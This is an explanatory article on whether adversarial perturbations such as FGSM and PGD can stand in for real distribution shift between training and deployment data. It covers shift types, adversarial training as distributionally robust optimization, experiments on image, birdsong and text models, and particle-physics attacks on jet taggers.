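# Whether adversarial perturbations can model realistic distribution shift between training and deployment data

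## What distribution shift and adversarial perturbations are

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it receives in use. It is a common reason that a classifier performs well in testing but badly in deployment. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, such as a photograph, that someone chooses using knowledge of the model to increase its error. Distribution shift can occur without an adversary, and researchers often discuss the two topics separately, as Wang, Pan and Wang point out in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026).

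Some researchers nevertheless use adversarial perturbations as a stand-in for distribution shift, because deployment data are often scarce or do not exist yet, whereas anyone who has the model and some labelled data can compute a perturbation. For example, *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) tests a shift detector on photographs altered by adding noise, rotating or zooming out, on images from other natural image collections, and on images produced by two standard adversarial attacks. It lists all of these as types of shift. Whether the attacks belong on that list depends on what the stand-in is used for.

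### Kinds of distribution shift

Developers usually assume that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the term distribution shift to any case where this fails, so that p_train ≠ p_test. With x for the input and y for the label, the joint probability factors in two ways, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, uses to sort the kinds of shift:

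P(x, y) = P(y|x) · P(x) = P(x|y) · P(y)

Under covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes while the relation between inputs and labels, P(y|x), stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The images differ in brightness and contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same.

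Under label shift, the distribution of labels, P(y), changes while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x|y), stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia predictor in August on chest X-rays, when 0.1 percent of the patients X-rayed have pneumonia. In January the predictor flags 5 percent of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more people have it. The same evidence should also be interpreted differently, since a cough is a weak sign of pneumonia in an ordinary month but a much stronger one in an epidemic.

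Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, P(y|x), while the inputs stay the same. Suppose an office trains a filter to block marketing newsletters and later decides to read them. The same mail arrives, but the correct label for the newsletters has changed. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the most difficult shift to adapt to, since P(y|x) is what a supervised model is trained to estimate.

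A shift can also make a cue misleading if the cue correlates with the label without determining it. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach, an example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The animal's shape is a core feature, which determines the label everywhere, while the grass is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label only in the training data. In the factorization above, P(y|x) stays the same if x is the whole image, because the animal on the beach is still a cow, but the probability of a cow given only the background changes a great deal.

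Real datasets usually combine several of these shifts. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a collection of wildlife photographs in which the test images come from new camera sites and the number of images varies widely between species. Across the more than 100,000 trained models in the study, several simultaneous shifts usually hurt performance more than a single shift did.

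All of these can be natural shifts, which arise from how people collect data or how the world varies. A synthetic corruption, by contrast, is a programmed change to test inputs, such as added noise, blur or fog.

Lipton and colleagues also point out that correcting for a shift is impossible without some assumption about what the training and deployment distributions have in common. Using adversarial perturbations to model the shift makes one such assumption, that the deployment data lie close to the training data by some stated measure.

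### Perturbations, norms and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that deep networks which classify images well can fail on altered copies that look the same to a person. They called these copies adversarial examples. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a chosen wrong label while every pixel stayed within its legal range. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced two small networks' accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused the same networks no errors, so the direction of the change evidently mattered more than its size.

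The size of a change is commonly measured with the L2 or L∞ norm. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature. The L∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single feature. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. For example, changing each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 under both norms. To compare attacks fairly across the two norms, Wang and colleagues multiply the L∞ limit by √d, where d is the number of features, to get the L2 limit.

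The budget, ε, is the maximum size of a perturbation under the stated norm. The perturbation set, S, contains every change an attack is allowed to make. S is a box around the input under an L∞ budget and a ball under an L2 budget.

The original rationale for small perturbation budgets was the limited precision of digital images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) observed that these images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the range. A classifier has no good reason to respond to changes too small to be stored. This argument gives a natural scale for ε when studying a classifier's stability, but not when studying distribution shift, since nightfall darkens a street scene by far more than 1/255 of the range.

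### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

θ is the model's weights and L is its loss, the number that training reduces. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss rises as each input feature rises. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Training also computes a gradient, but with respect to the weights, and changes the weights to lower the loss.

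For example, a classifier with two features and weights (2, −1) computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and predicts a positive label when the score is positive. The input (0.5, 0.2) has a positive true label and a score of 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Raising x₁ raises the score and lowers the loss, while raising x₂ lowers the score and raises the loss, so the signs of the loss gradient are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves the input to (0.4, 0.3), and the score falls to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The classifier is still correct, but by a smaller margin. Changing its prediction would require an ε above 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

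The fall of 0.3 is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 1). For a linear classifier, no other change within the L∞ budget lowers the score more, so FGSM is exact. Moving each feature up or down by 0.1 at random would instead change the score by +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 or −0.3 with equal probability, which averages to zero. The gap between chosen and random changes widens with the number of features. If a linear classifier had 1,000 features and the same average absolute weight, 1.5, its score would fall by 150 under a perturbation that moves each feature by only 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in general this way, arguing that networks behave linearly enough for many tiny changes to add up. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM made one of their networks misclassify 89.4 percent of test images.

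For a network whose loss surface bends, one long step can miss the worst point in the box. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The projection Π brings the result back within the budget. Under L∞, it clips any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value. PGD gives no improvement in the two-feature example. Three steps of 0.04 would move each feature 0.12 from its original value, but clipping reduces the change to 0.1, so the input ends at (0.4, 0.3) as before.

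Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack and put attack and defence into one formula, which defines adversarial training:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, which searches the set S for the perturbation δ that most raises the loss on each training example. The outer minimization is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average of those worst losses. In practice, the developer perturbs each batch of training inputs using the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed batch. The label y stays the same, on the assumption that a change within the budget does not alter what the input shows. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an equal mixture of unperturbed and FGSM losses, which cut their network's error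 on FGSM examples from 89.4 to 17.9 percent.

If the inner maximum in the min-max formula is small for an input, no perturbation in S will fool the model on that input. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S, and even inside S it depends on how well the search finds the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that gradient methods seldom miss a much worse point. Their MNIST network, trained with PGD at ε = 0.3, kept 89.3 percent accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. After standard training, meaning training on unperturbed inputs, a network of the same design fell from 99.2 to 6.4 percent under FGSM alone.

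FGSM is less dependable than PGD for training. Mądry and colleagues report that at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples fit the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and are not robust to PGD. At small budgets, the loss is often close to linear inside the box, so the two attacks find similar points and FGSM is a reasonable substitute that needs a fraction of the computation.

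### Three meanings of "modelling" a shift

The claim that adversarial perturbations model a distribution shift can mean that the perturbed data resemble the shifted data, that the drop in accuracy under the attack bounds the drop under the shift, or that training on perturbed data improves accuracy under the shift. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

Resemblance is the most demanding of them. An attack that changes inputs and keeps their labels cannot reproduce label shift, which is a change in the mix of labels. It could resemble covariate shift, but there is no general reason to expect this, and Goodfellow and colleagues, who invented FGSM, did not. They contrasted their method with ordinary data augmentation, which adds changes such as translations that developers expect to meet in the test set. They wrote that FGSM inputs are "unlikely to occur naturally"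 and serve to expose flaws in the model.

An adversarial perturbation can bound the damage from a distribution shift without resembling that shift. If a badly calibrated sensor reads the first feature 0.05 too low and leaves the second alone, the input to the earlier classifier with weights (2, −1) becomes (0.45, 0.2) and the score becomes 0.7. FGSM at ε = 0.1 gave a lower score of 0.5, so it overstated the damage, although it moved both features and the sensor moved only one. The score stays at or above 0.5 for every shift that changes neither feature by more than 0.1. This bound can fail for larger shifts. If the sensor reads the first feature 0.3 too low, for example, the score drops to 0.2, well below the FGSM score.

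Adversarial training can also improve accuracy under a shift that the perturbations do not resemble. In a linear classifier, it penalizes large weights, because the damage a perturbation can do is proportional to the sum of their magnitudes. Suppose that training drives the second weight to zero, leaving (2, 0), and that the second feature then rises by 2 in deployment, twenty times the perturbation budget of 0.1. The original classifier's score drops from 0.8 to −1.2, an error, while the new one's stays at 1.0. Training removed the dependence on the second feature that caused the error. It could equally have removed a weight that the classifier needed, so the gain is a matter of luck unless something is known about which features will shift.

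*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial training on a real distribution shift. The networks were trained on recordings that mostly feature a single bird, then tested on continuous recordings from fixed sensors in the field, with background noise and overlapping calls. During training, FGSM with ε = 0.1 was applied to the spectrograms, the images of sound that the networks take as input. Across seven test sets, average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that counts every species equally, rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network design and from 0.38 to 0.42 for another. The test recordings had no adversarial perturbations, and FGSM patterns do not resemble wind or a second bird, so the gain did not depend on the perturbations looking like the real shift.

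The networks also did not have to withstand the attack. Under PGD at ε = 0.05, half the ε used in training, every network scored below 0.01 on a measure of retained performance where 1 means unharmed, regardless of how it was trained. The result is limited as evidence about FGSM. Training also perturbed the networks' weights, so the input perturbations may explain only part of the result. The researchers also chose ε by checking performance on an eighth set of field recordings, so they had some shifted data to tune on.

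In *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022) used FGSM to imitate errors in the simulated collisions used to train jet taggers, classifiers that identify which kind of particle started a narrow spray of particles. They expected better performance on real detector data only if FGSM reproduces those errors. Such a resemblance would be a good reason to expect the gain, but the birdsong result suggests that it is not the only one.

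### Four views of the practice

Researchers disagree about which of these claims hold for real shifts. The most hopeful view is that training against the worst case protects against unknown shifts that stay near the training data. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) extends robustness guarantees from adversarial examples to any test distribution within a fixed distance. A more modest view is that an attack only bounds the damage a shift can do and does not describe the shift. Critics argue that real shifts differ in kind from adversarial perturbations, so resistance to an attack is poor evidence of reliability in deployment. Others would keep the worst-case approach but change the perturbation set. For example, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) develops a method that trains a generative model on real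 variation so that the set contains changes that actually occur.

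## The case that worst-case training covers unknown nearby shifts

A developer who does not know how deployment data will differ from training data can still prepare for every difference up to a certain size. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to minimize its worst expected loss over a set of distributions near the training distribution. If the deployment distribution is in the set, the model's expected loss on it cannot exceed that worst case. Adversarial training is DRO for one particular set of distributions, and this equivalence is the strongest theoretical reason to use adversarial perturbations to model distribution shift.

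Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) go further in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*. They count adversarial perturbation among three building blocks of more complex shifts, alongside changes in subgroups and data of an unseen kind.

### Wasserstein distance

To say which distributions are "near" the training distribution, DRO needs a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose P is the training distribution and Q the deployment distribution. A matching π pairs the inputs of P with those of Q so that all the probability in both is used up. Many matchings are possible, and the distance comes from the one that moves inputs least. Two versions matter here:

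W₁(P, Q) = min over π of the average of ‖x − x′‖

W∞(P, Q) = min over π of the largest ‖x − x′‖

Here x is an input from P, x′ is its partner from Q, and ‖x − x′‖ is the size of the change under a chosen norm, such as L∞.

The two versions can differ greatly. In an example from *Adversarial flows* (2024), a mathematical study of attacks, all the probability starts at 0 and a small fraction of it moves to 1. If the fraction is 1 percent, W₁ is 0.01, the average distance moved. W∞ is 1 because it measures the largest distance, and it stays at 1 however small the fraction becomes. A sensor that fails badly on one reading in a hundred therefore causes a small shift under W₁ and a large one under W∞.

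Other measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, work best when both distributions contain the same possible inputs in different proportions. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) point out in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that the set of distributions within some Wasserstein distance of P also includes ones with inputs that never occur in P. This makes Wasserstein distance the more natural choice for unfamiliar data. The paper treats inputs with different labels as infinitely far apart, so no distribution within a finite distance changes any labels.

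### Why adversarial training is a form of DRO

Consider every distribution Q that someone could produce by moving each training input by at most ε and keeping its label. These are the distributions with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε. The equivalence is that

max over Q of E_Q[L(θ, x, y)] = E_P[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The left side is the worst expected loss over all these distributions, which DRO minimizes. The right side is the adversarial training loss.

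The proof shows that neither side can be larger than the other. For any Q in the set, the matching assigns each deployment input x′ a training input x that has the same label and lies within ε of it. Since x′ is an allowed perturbation of x, the loss at x′ is at most the maximum loss within ε of x. Averaging over all the pairs shows that the expected loss under Q is at most the adversarial loss.

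Suppose the attack moves every training input to the worst point within ε. The moved inputs form a distribution that belongs to the set, because no input has moved by more than ε. The expected loss on this distribution is the adversarial loss, which is also the upper limit for every distribution in the set. The highest expected loss over the set therefore equals the adversarial loss.

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves this under mild conditions, including that inputs have a bounded range, as pixels do. It credits Gao and coauthors (2017) with the result for a finite set of training points, which was later extended to general distributions. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021), which uses the equivalence to defend against tampered training data, credits it to two other groups.

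The equality assumes that the attack finds the exact maximum, which FGSM and PGD may miss. It also depends on W∞. Under W₁, the worst distribution may leave most inputs unchanged and move a few very far. The survey shows that for convex losses with a limited slope, the worst expected loss over distributions within W₁ distance r is the ordinary loss plus r times the steepest slope. The distributions that approach this worst case move a shrinking fraction of the data increasingly far.

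This difference affects the accuracy of the two-feature classifier with weights (2, −1). Suppose every input is positive and has a score of 0.8, so that an attack must move it by about 0.27 to change the prediction. If no input may move by more than 0.1, accuracy stays at 100 percent. If only the average movement must stay within 0.1, an attack can move 37 percent of the inputs far enough to change their predictions and leave the rest unchanged, which lowers accuracy to 63 percent. Ordinary adversarial training prepares a model for a shift that moves every input slightly, but it doesn't ensure accuracy under a shift that moves a few inputs a long way.

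### What the guarantee covers

The same matching argument applies to accuracy. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label everywhere within ε of 90 percent of the inputs. Under any shift that preserves labels and moves each input by at most ε, the classifier still labels those 90 percent correctly, so its accuracy is at least 90 percent. This includes shifts that don't resemble an attack, such as a slight darkening of every image, a faint pattern from a new lens or a combination of effects that nobody anticipated.

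For example, take three positive inputs with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 under the two-feature classifier. A perturbation with ε = 0.1 can lower each score by at most 0.3, to 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. Two of the three predictions stay correct, so accuracy is at least 67 percent under every shift within the budget. The real accuracy can be much higher. The badly calibrated sensor, for instance, would leave all three predictions correct.

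Under this argument, the errors in simulated collisions only have to fit within the perturbation budget. FGSM does not have to reproduce them, although Stein and colleagues assumed that it must.

The guarantee ends abruptly at the budget ε. If every input had a score of 0.31, the classifier would be 100 percent accurate under any shift of size 0.1, but a shift of size 0.104 could lower every score by 0.312 and reduce accuracy to zero. The theory neither rules out such a collapse just beyond ε nor gives its probability. Whether real shifts fit within the budgets researchers normally use is an empirical question, and critics argue that they usually do not.

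Some shifts also lie outside the set even when no individual input looks unusual. Suppose 10 percent of the training images show night scenes and 50 percent of the deployment images do. Any matching must pair many daytime images with night images, so W∞ is at least the smallest distance between a daytime image and a night image. A change in proportions that a person might consider minor therefore requires a very large change in pixels. Label shift lies outside the set at any budget because it forces the matching to pair inputs with different labels, and the distance between those is infinite.

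An attack can miss an error, so a strict guarantee requires a proof for each input. Sampling error is a smaller problem. If 90 percent of 10,000 independent test inputs have such a proof, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

One objection to worst-case training is that natural shifts, unlike adversarial perturbations, are not chosen to maximize a model's error. Random noise does far less damage than an attack of the same size. Training for the worst distribution in the set may therefore reduce accuracy on the distributions that are likely in deployment.

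Defenders of worst-case training can reply that the developer decides how pessimistic to be. A small budget excludes extreme distributions and usually costs little accuracy. Sinha and colleagues offer a softer form of control, which replaces the fixed budget with a penalty on distance. Their method minimizes

the mean over x of sup over z of [L(z) − γ c(z, x)]

For each training input x, the attack looks for the point z with the highest loss after subtracting a penalty of γ times c. Here c is usually the squared distance from x to z, but it is infinite if the label changes. A high γ keeps z close to x, and a low γ allows large perturbations.

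The penalty also changes how far each input moves. Suppose the loss rises at a constant slope g along a single feature. Moving an input by a distance d raises the loss by gd and adds a penalty of γd², so the attack does best at d = g/(2γ). With γ = 2, an input where the slope is 1 moves by 0.25, while an input where the slope is 4 moves by 1. Doubling γ halves both distances. FGSM would move both inputs by the same ε, whereas the penalized attack moves inputs furthest where the model is most sensitive and hardly moves them where the loss is nearly flat.

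Sinha and colleagues relate this form to a limit, ρ, on the average cost of movement. They use a duality result under which the worst expected loss within that limit is the minimum over all γ of γρ plus the penalized loss. Any single γ therefore gives an upper bound. If the penalized loss is 0.20 at γ = 2, no shift with an average squared movement of 0.05 can raise the expected loss above 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30, leaving sampling error aside. Because the limit is on an average, it also covers shifts that move a few inputs far and the rest very little.

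The penalty also makes the worst perturbation easier to compute. Finding the worst perturbation within a fixed budget is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, a common type whose output has a sharp corner at zero. With smooth activations and a high enough γ, the penalty outweighs the curvature of the loss, so the penalized problem has a single peak that gradient steps reliably find. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as standard training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

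On MNIST, the condition for a single peak held for 98 percent of the training images at the chosen γ. Every method tested, including FGSM and PGD training, kept at least 99 percent accuracy on unperturbed test images, so worst-case training barely reduced accuracy there. Against small attacks, the penalized method made fewer errors than the others.

This reply to the objection has a limitation, because a developer can make the worst case less pessimistic only by covering fewer shifts. The guarantees hold only for what the researchers call small to moderate robustness. At a low γ the single peak disappears, the method becomes a heuristic like PGD training, and in their tests it did worse than competing methods against large attacks. They also warn that the allowance for sampling error may be too large for security-critical use.

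### Generating data from imaginary targets

Worst-case training is appealing in practice because it needs no data from the target. Domain adaptation, the usual alternative, trains on labelled source data and at least some unlabelled data from a known target. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) note in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* that domain adaptation is often impractical for robots, because each new task, environment and camera setup creates a different target that may become known only after deployment. They adapted the penalized method to work from a single source.

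Their main change was to the measure of distance. Adding colour to a greyscale digit changes many pixels a great deal but leaves the digit the same. They therefore measured distance between the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, which they took to reflect an image's meaning better than its pixels do. The algorithm alternates between two phases:

1. Train the network on the current dataset for a fixed number of steps.
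2. Copy a set of images and change each copy by gradient steps that raise its loss, minus γ times the distance its hidden-layer features have moved. Add the altered copies to the dataset with their original labels.

Each later round starts from the previous round's images, so the generated data can drift further and further from the source. The researchers describe the result as data from a fictitious target that is hard for the current model.

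In the first experiment, they trained networks on 10,000 MNIST images and tested them on four other digit datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent with γ = 1 and four rounds of generation.

| Test set | Standard training | Adversarial augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.3 | 33.5 |
| MNIST-M (digits on coloured backgrounds) | 54.8 | 58.4 |
| SYN (computer-generated digits) | 40.6 | 44.1 |
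| USPS (handwritten postal codes) | 78.9 | 76.8 |

Even with gains of three to five points, the models misread two thirds of the house numbers. The gains did not depend much on γ. With four rounds, every value tested from 0.000001 to 10,000 beat standard training on the first three collections. This is useful to a developer without target data, who has no good way to tune γ.

On USPS, the collection most like MNIST, accuracy was slightly below that of standard training at all 44 combinations of γ and number of rounds, though often by less than the variation between runs. A method that protects against nearby shifts should do best on this collection. Volpi and colleagues suggest that the search for hard examples misses images this similar to MNIST. The result does not contradict the guarantee, which limits the worst loss over a set of distributions but does not ensure an improvement on each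 one. It does show that the gains in this experiment did not come from covering the nearest shift.

A comparison with ADDA, a domain adaptation method that trains on unlabelled target images, also supports this conclusion. ADDA clearly beat adversarial augmentation on USPS and was slightly better on MNIST-M. But adversarial augmentation did better on the computer-generated digits, without training on any of them, and ADDA failed to train on the house numbers.

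The second experiment used simulated driving scenes. The network labeled every pixel as road, car, building and so on. Its score was the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, with 100 as a perfect match. The researchers trained on 900 images from one place in one condition, such as a highway at night, and tested in two other places under five conditions each. When the training images came from the highway, adversarial augmentation improved the score in all 50 combinations of training and test conditions. For a network trained only on highway scenes at night, the average score rose from 13.1 to 21.8.

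Training on scenes from a city modelled on New York gave less consistent results. When those scenes came from spring, the score fell in nine of the ten tests, and the average dropped from 20.2 to 17.9. A developer who had only the spring images could not have known this in advance.

Measuring distance by the network's features makes these results harder to connect to a guarantee. The features come from the model and change during training, so a shift that looks small to a person may be large in feature distance. Without target data, nobody can check whether a snowy street lies within the distance that training covered. The experiments support the claim that hard examples improve learning more strongly than the claim that the fictitious targets included the real ones.

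### From training examples to shifted data

The equivalence concerns expected loss over the whole training distribution, but a developer has only a finite sample from it. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, bridged this gap with a bound that depends on how stable the model is around its training examples. Let s be the average, over those examples, of the largest change in loss that a perturbation of size 2r can cause. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − q, the worst expected loss within W∞ distance r differs from the training loss by no more than

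s + M √( [ (2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 + 2 log(1/q) ] / n )

M is the highest possible loss, d the number of input features, D the greatest total difference between two inputs, and n the number of training examples. A more stable model has a smaller s and so a tighter bound, and more examples shrink the second term. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, unlike Sinha and colleagues' bound. Yi and colleagues also proved that adversarial training reaches the required stability if the loss function's shape meets certain conditions, including having a single peak within the budget around each input.

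The bound is far too loose to certify a real image classifier. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 features. If D is 1,000 and r is 0.1, the exponent is 200,001, and the number of training images would have to exceed 6,144 raised to that power before the second term became small. The theorem is useful only for its qualitative conclusion that stability near the training data helps under nearby shifts. Yi and colleagues add that the theorem does not apply to distant shifts, such as from photographs to cartoons, where most pixels change.

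They then tested adversarial training on CIFAR10-C, a copy of the CIFAR10 test images with 15 types of synthetic corruption. The table gives accuracy in percent at the strongest level of corruption.

| Test images | Standard training | L2 adversarial training | L∞ adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 94.8 | 94.9 | 93.5 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 57.8 | 71.0 | 73.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 34.8 | 70.4 | 80.2 |
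| Fog | 67.0 | 51.1 | 41.0 |
| Altered contrast | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.1 |

The average gain of 13 to 16 points came with almost no loss on clean images, which is good evidence against the objection that worst-case training is too pessimistic. But L∞ training led to a loss of 26 points in fog. Yi and colleagues speculate that fog, brightness and contrast changes rescale the adversarial perturbation. The theory doesn't predict on which corruptions performance will improve or decline, because it covers only those small enough to fit within the perturbation budget.

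On ImageNet-C, the equivalent test for a much larger collection of photographs, adversarial training helped with all 15 corruptions. Average accuracy rose from 15.0 percent to 36.3 percent with L2 training and 33.4 percent with L∞ training. On clean images, L2 training lowered accuracy from 74.0 to 73.7 percent, and L∞ training lowered it to 68.4 percent.

Yi and colleagues also tested natural shifts in text, using the language model BERT and perturbing the vectors that represent words. With L2 training, a classifier trained on short expert film reviews and tested on long reviews by ordinary viewers improved from 90.1 to 91.5 percent. Another, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another in telephone conversations, improved from 81.6 to 83.6 percent on face-to-face conversations. A model that scores the similarity of sentences, trained on video captions and tested on image captions,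 did slightly worse, with its correlation with human ratings falling from 84.1 to 83.6. A long review is not a small perturbation of a short one, so the bound cannot explain the gains. Adversarial training probably made the models less sensitive in a more general way, as the birdsong results also suggest.

### Recent extensions and the choice of budget

Theorists are still working on the gap between a sample and its distribution. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) develops central limit theorems, which describe how estimates fluctuate around their true values as samples grow. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026) addresses a wider family of distances. Better statistical methods can make estimates of the worst loss within a given distance more precise, but developers cannot use them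 to predict how far the deployment data will move.

*Generalist++* (2025) aims to reduce the trade-offs of adversarial training. At the strongest level of CIFAR10-C, it reached 77.8 percent accuracy, compared with 75.2 percent for ordinary adversarial training. This gain is small next to the gain Yi and colleagues found when they replaced standard training, but it indicates that ordinary adversarial training does not provide all the available benefit.

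The claim that the method needs no target data is weakest on the choice of budget. Yi and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR10-C first rises and then falls as the budget grows, because the loss of accuracy on clean images eventually outweighs the extra stability. Finding the peak requires some shifted data, such as the extra field recordings that Heinrich and colleagues had. Volpi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training several networks with different values of γ and using whichever was most confident about each test image. This raised accuracy on the more distant digit collections but again brought no improvement on USPS. It also assumes that a network's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar data, and it is hard to apply to tasks such as labelling a driving scene, where the network makes a separate prediction for every pixel.

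## The case that attacks bound the damage from a shift without describing it

Worst-case training protects a model only if the deployment data lie within the perturbation budget, which developers usually cannot check in advance. In *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, Nachman and Shimmin (2019) developed a more modest view for particle physics, that an attack only bounds the damage from a shift.

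Particle physicists train classifiers on simulated collisions, because a simulation records which particle produced each jet. They then apply the classifiers to real collisions. The simulation is never exact, and physicists call the difference mismodelling. To look for it, they compare simulated and real data in a control region, a part of the data where they expect few of the particles they are searching for. They usually compare one quantity at a time, such as the mass of a jet. A network with 200 inputs may depend on combinations of inputs that these comparisons miss.

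Nachman and Shimmin imagine a demon that alters each measurement before physicists see it, confusing the classifier as much as possible while changing little that anyone would check. Mismodelling is not designed to confuse the classifier, so it should do less damage. If a network withstands the demon's changes, physicists can ignore mismodelling of the same kind and size. If the network fails, the attack gives only what they call a "(potentially weak) upper bound" on the real damage.

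Suppose that in simulation a tagger accepts 60 percent of the jets it should. If the worst perturbation in the set lowers this to 58 percent, physicists can add two percentage points to their uncertainty and continue using the tagger. If it lowers the rate to 10 percent, the rate on real data might still be 59 percent, and physicists know only that the tagger needs closer study.

### Attacks on two jet taggers

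Nachman and Shimmin tested the idea on simulated jets. The signal jets came from Z bosons, heavy particles that decay into two quarks, and the far more common background jets came from single quarks and gluons. They compared two networks by AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. A low-level network received the momentum and two angles of up to 64 constituents of each jet, about 200 numbers, and reached an AUC of 0.88. A high-level network used only four quantities that physicists compute from those numbers, including the jet's mass, and reached 0.79.

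They measured damage by its effect on a search for new particles. With S signal events and B background events, the significance of a discovery is about S/√B. A classifier that keeps a fraction s of the signal and b of the background multiplies this by s/√b, which is called the relative discovery significance. For example, keeping half the signal and 4 percent of the background gives 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The low-level network reached about 2.5 at its best threshold and the high-level network about 1.5.

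The first attack applied FGSM ten times with steps of 0.001, so no constituent's momentum changed by more than about 1 percent. It altered only signal jets, to make them look like background. Both networks lost about 30 percent of their relative discovery significance. The high-level network's best threshold also moved, so a physicist who had chosen the threshold on unperturbed simulation would have had a relative significance below 1, worse than using no classifier. As a control, Nachman and Shimmin also perturbed the constituents at random by the same amounts, to separate the effect of a change's direction from that of its size.

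Nachman and Shimmin considered this attack too artificial, because it left the background alone and did not have to preserve anything that physicists check. For the second attack, they trained another network to perturb the jets. It learned one rule and applied it to every jet, signal or background, much as a miscalibrated detector would. They trained it to make signal jets look like background to the tagger, and penalized it for changing a background jet's mass, momentum or tagger output, because physicists have plenty of recorded background jets and would notice the change. The rule could change each constituent's momentum by at most 2 percent.

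At the planned threshold, the low-level network's significance was about 25 percent lower than the simulation predicted, and the high-level network's was about 15 percent lower. In the control region, the perturbed jets matched the unperturbed simulation in mass, momentum and tagger output within statistical error. Physicists who ran these comparisons would have found nothing wrong and might have missed a discovery or ruled out a correct theory.

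The attack degraded the high-level network less, partly because that network depends heavily on jet mass, which the attack had to preserve. The bound therefore shrinks when the checks cover what the network uses. Training also mattered. When Nachman and Shimmin stopped training the low-level network once it matched the high-level network's performance, the attack hardly affected it, except with some random starting weights.

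### CONSERVAttack

Physicists also check the correlations between features, so an attack has to preserve those too if it is to stay hidden. The earlier method in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) doesn't preserve them. It replaces some of an event's values with random draws from the same features' distributions. This barely changes each distribution, but it pushes the correlations between the resampled features towards zero, which a routine check would reveal.

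Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, designed CONSERVAttack to pass both checks. For each event, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every feature and keep only its sign, as FGSM does.
2. List several candidate values for each feature, at increasing distances in the direction that raises the loss.
3. For each candidate, calculate how much it would change the feature's histogram over the whole dataset and how much it would change the table of correlations between features.
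4. Choose the candidate with the smallest weighted sum of the two changes, or leave the feature alone if every candidate exceeds a set limit.
5. Repeat for ten rounds, skipping events that the classifier already gets wrong.

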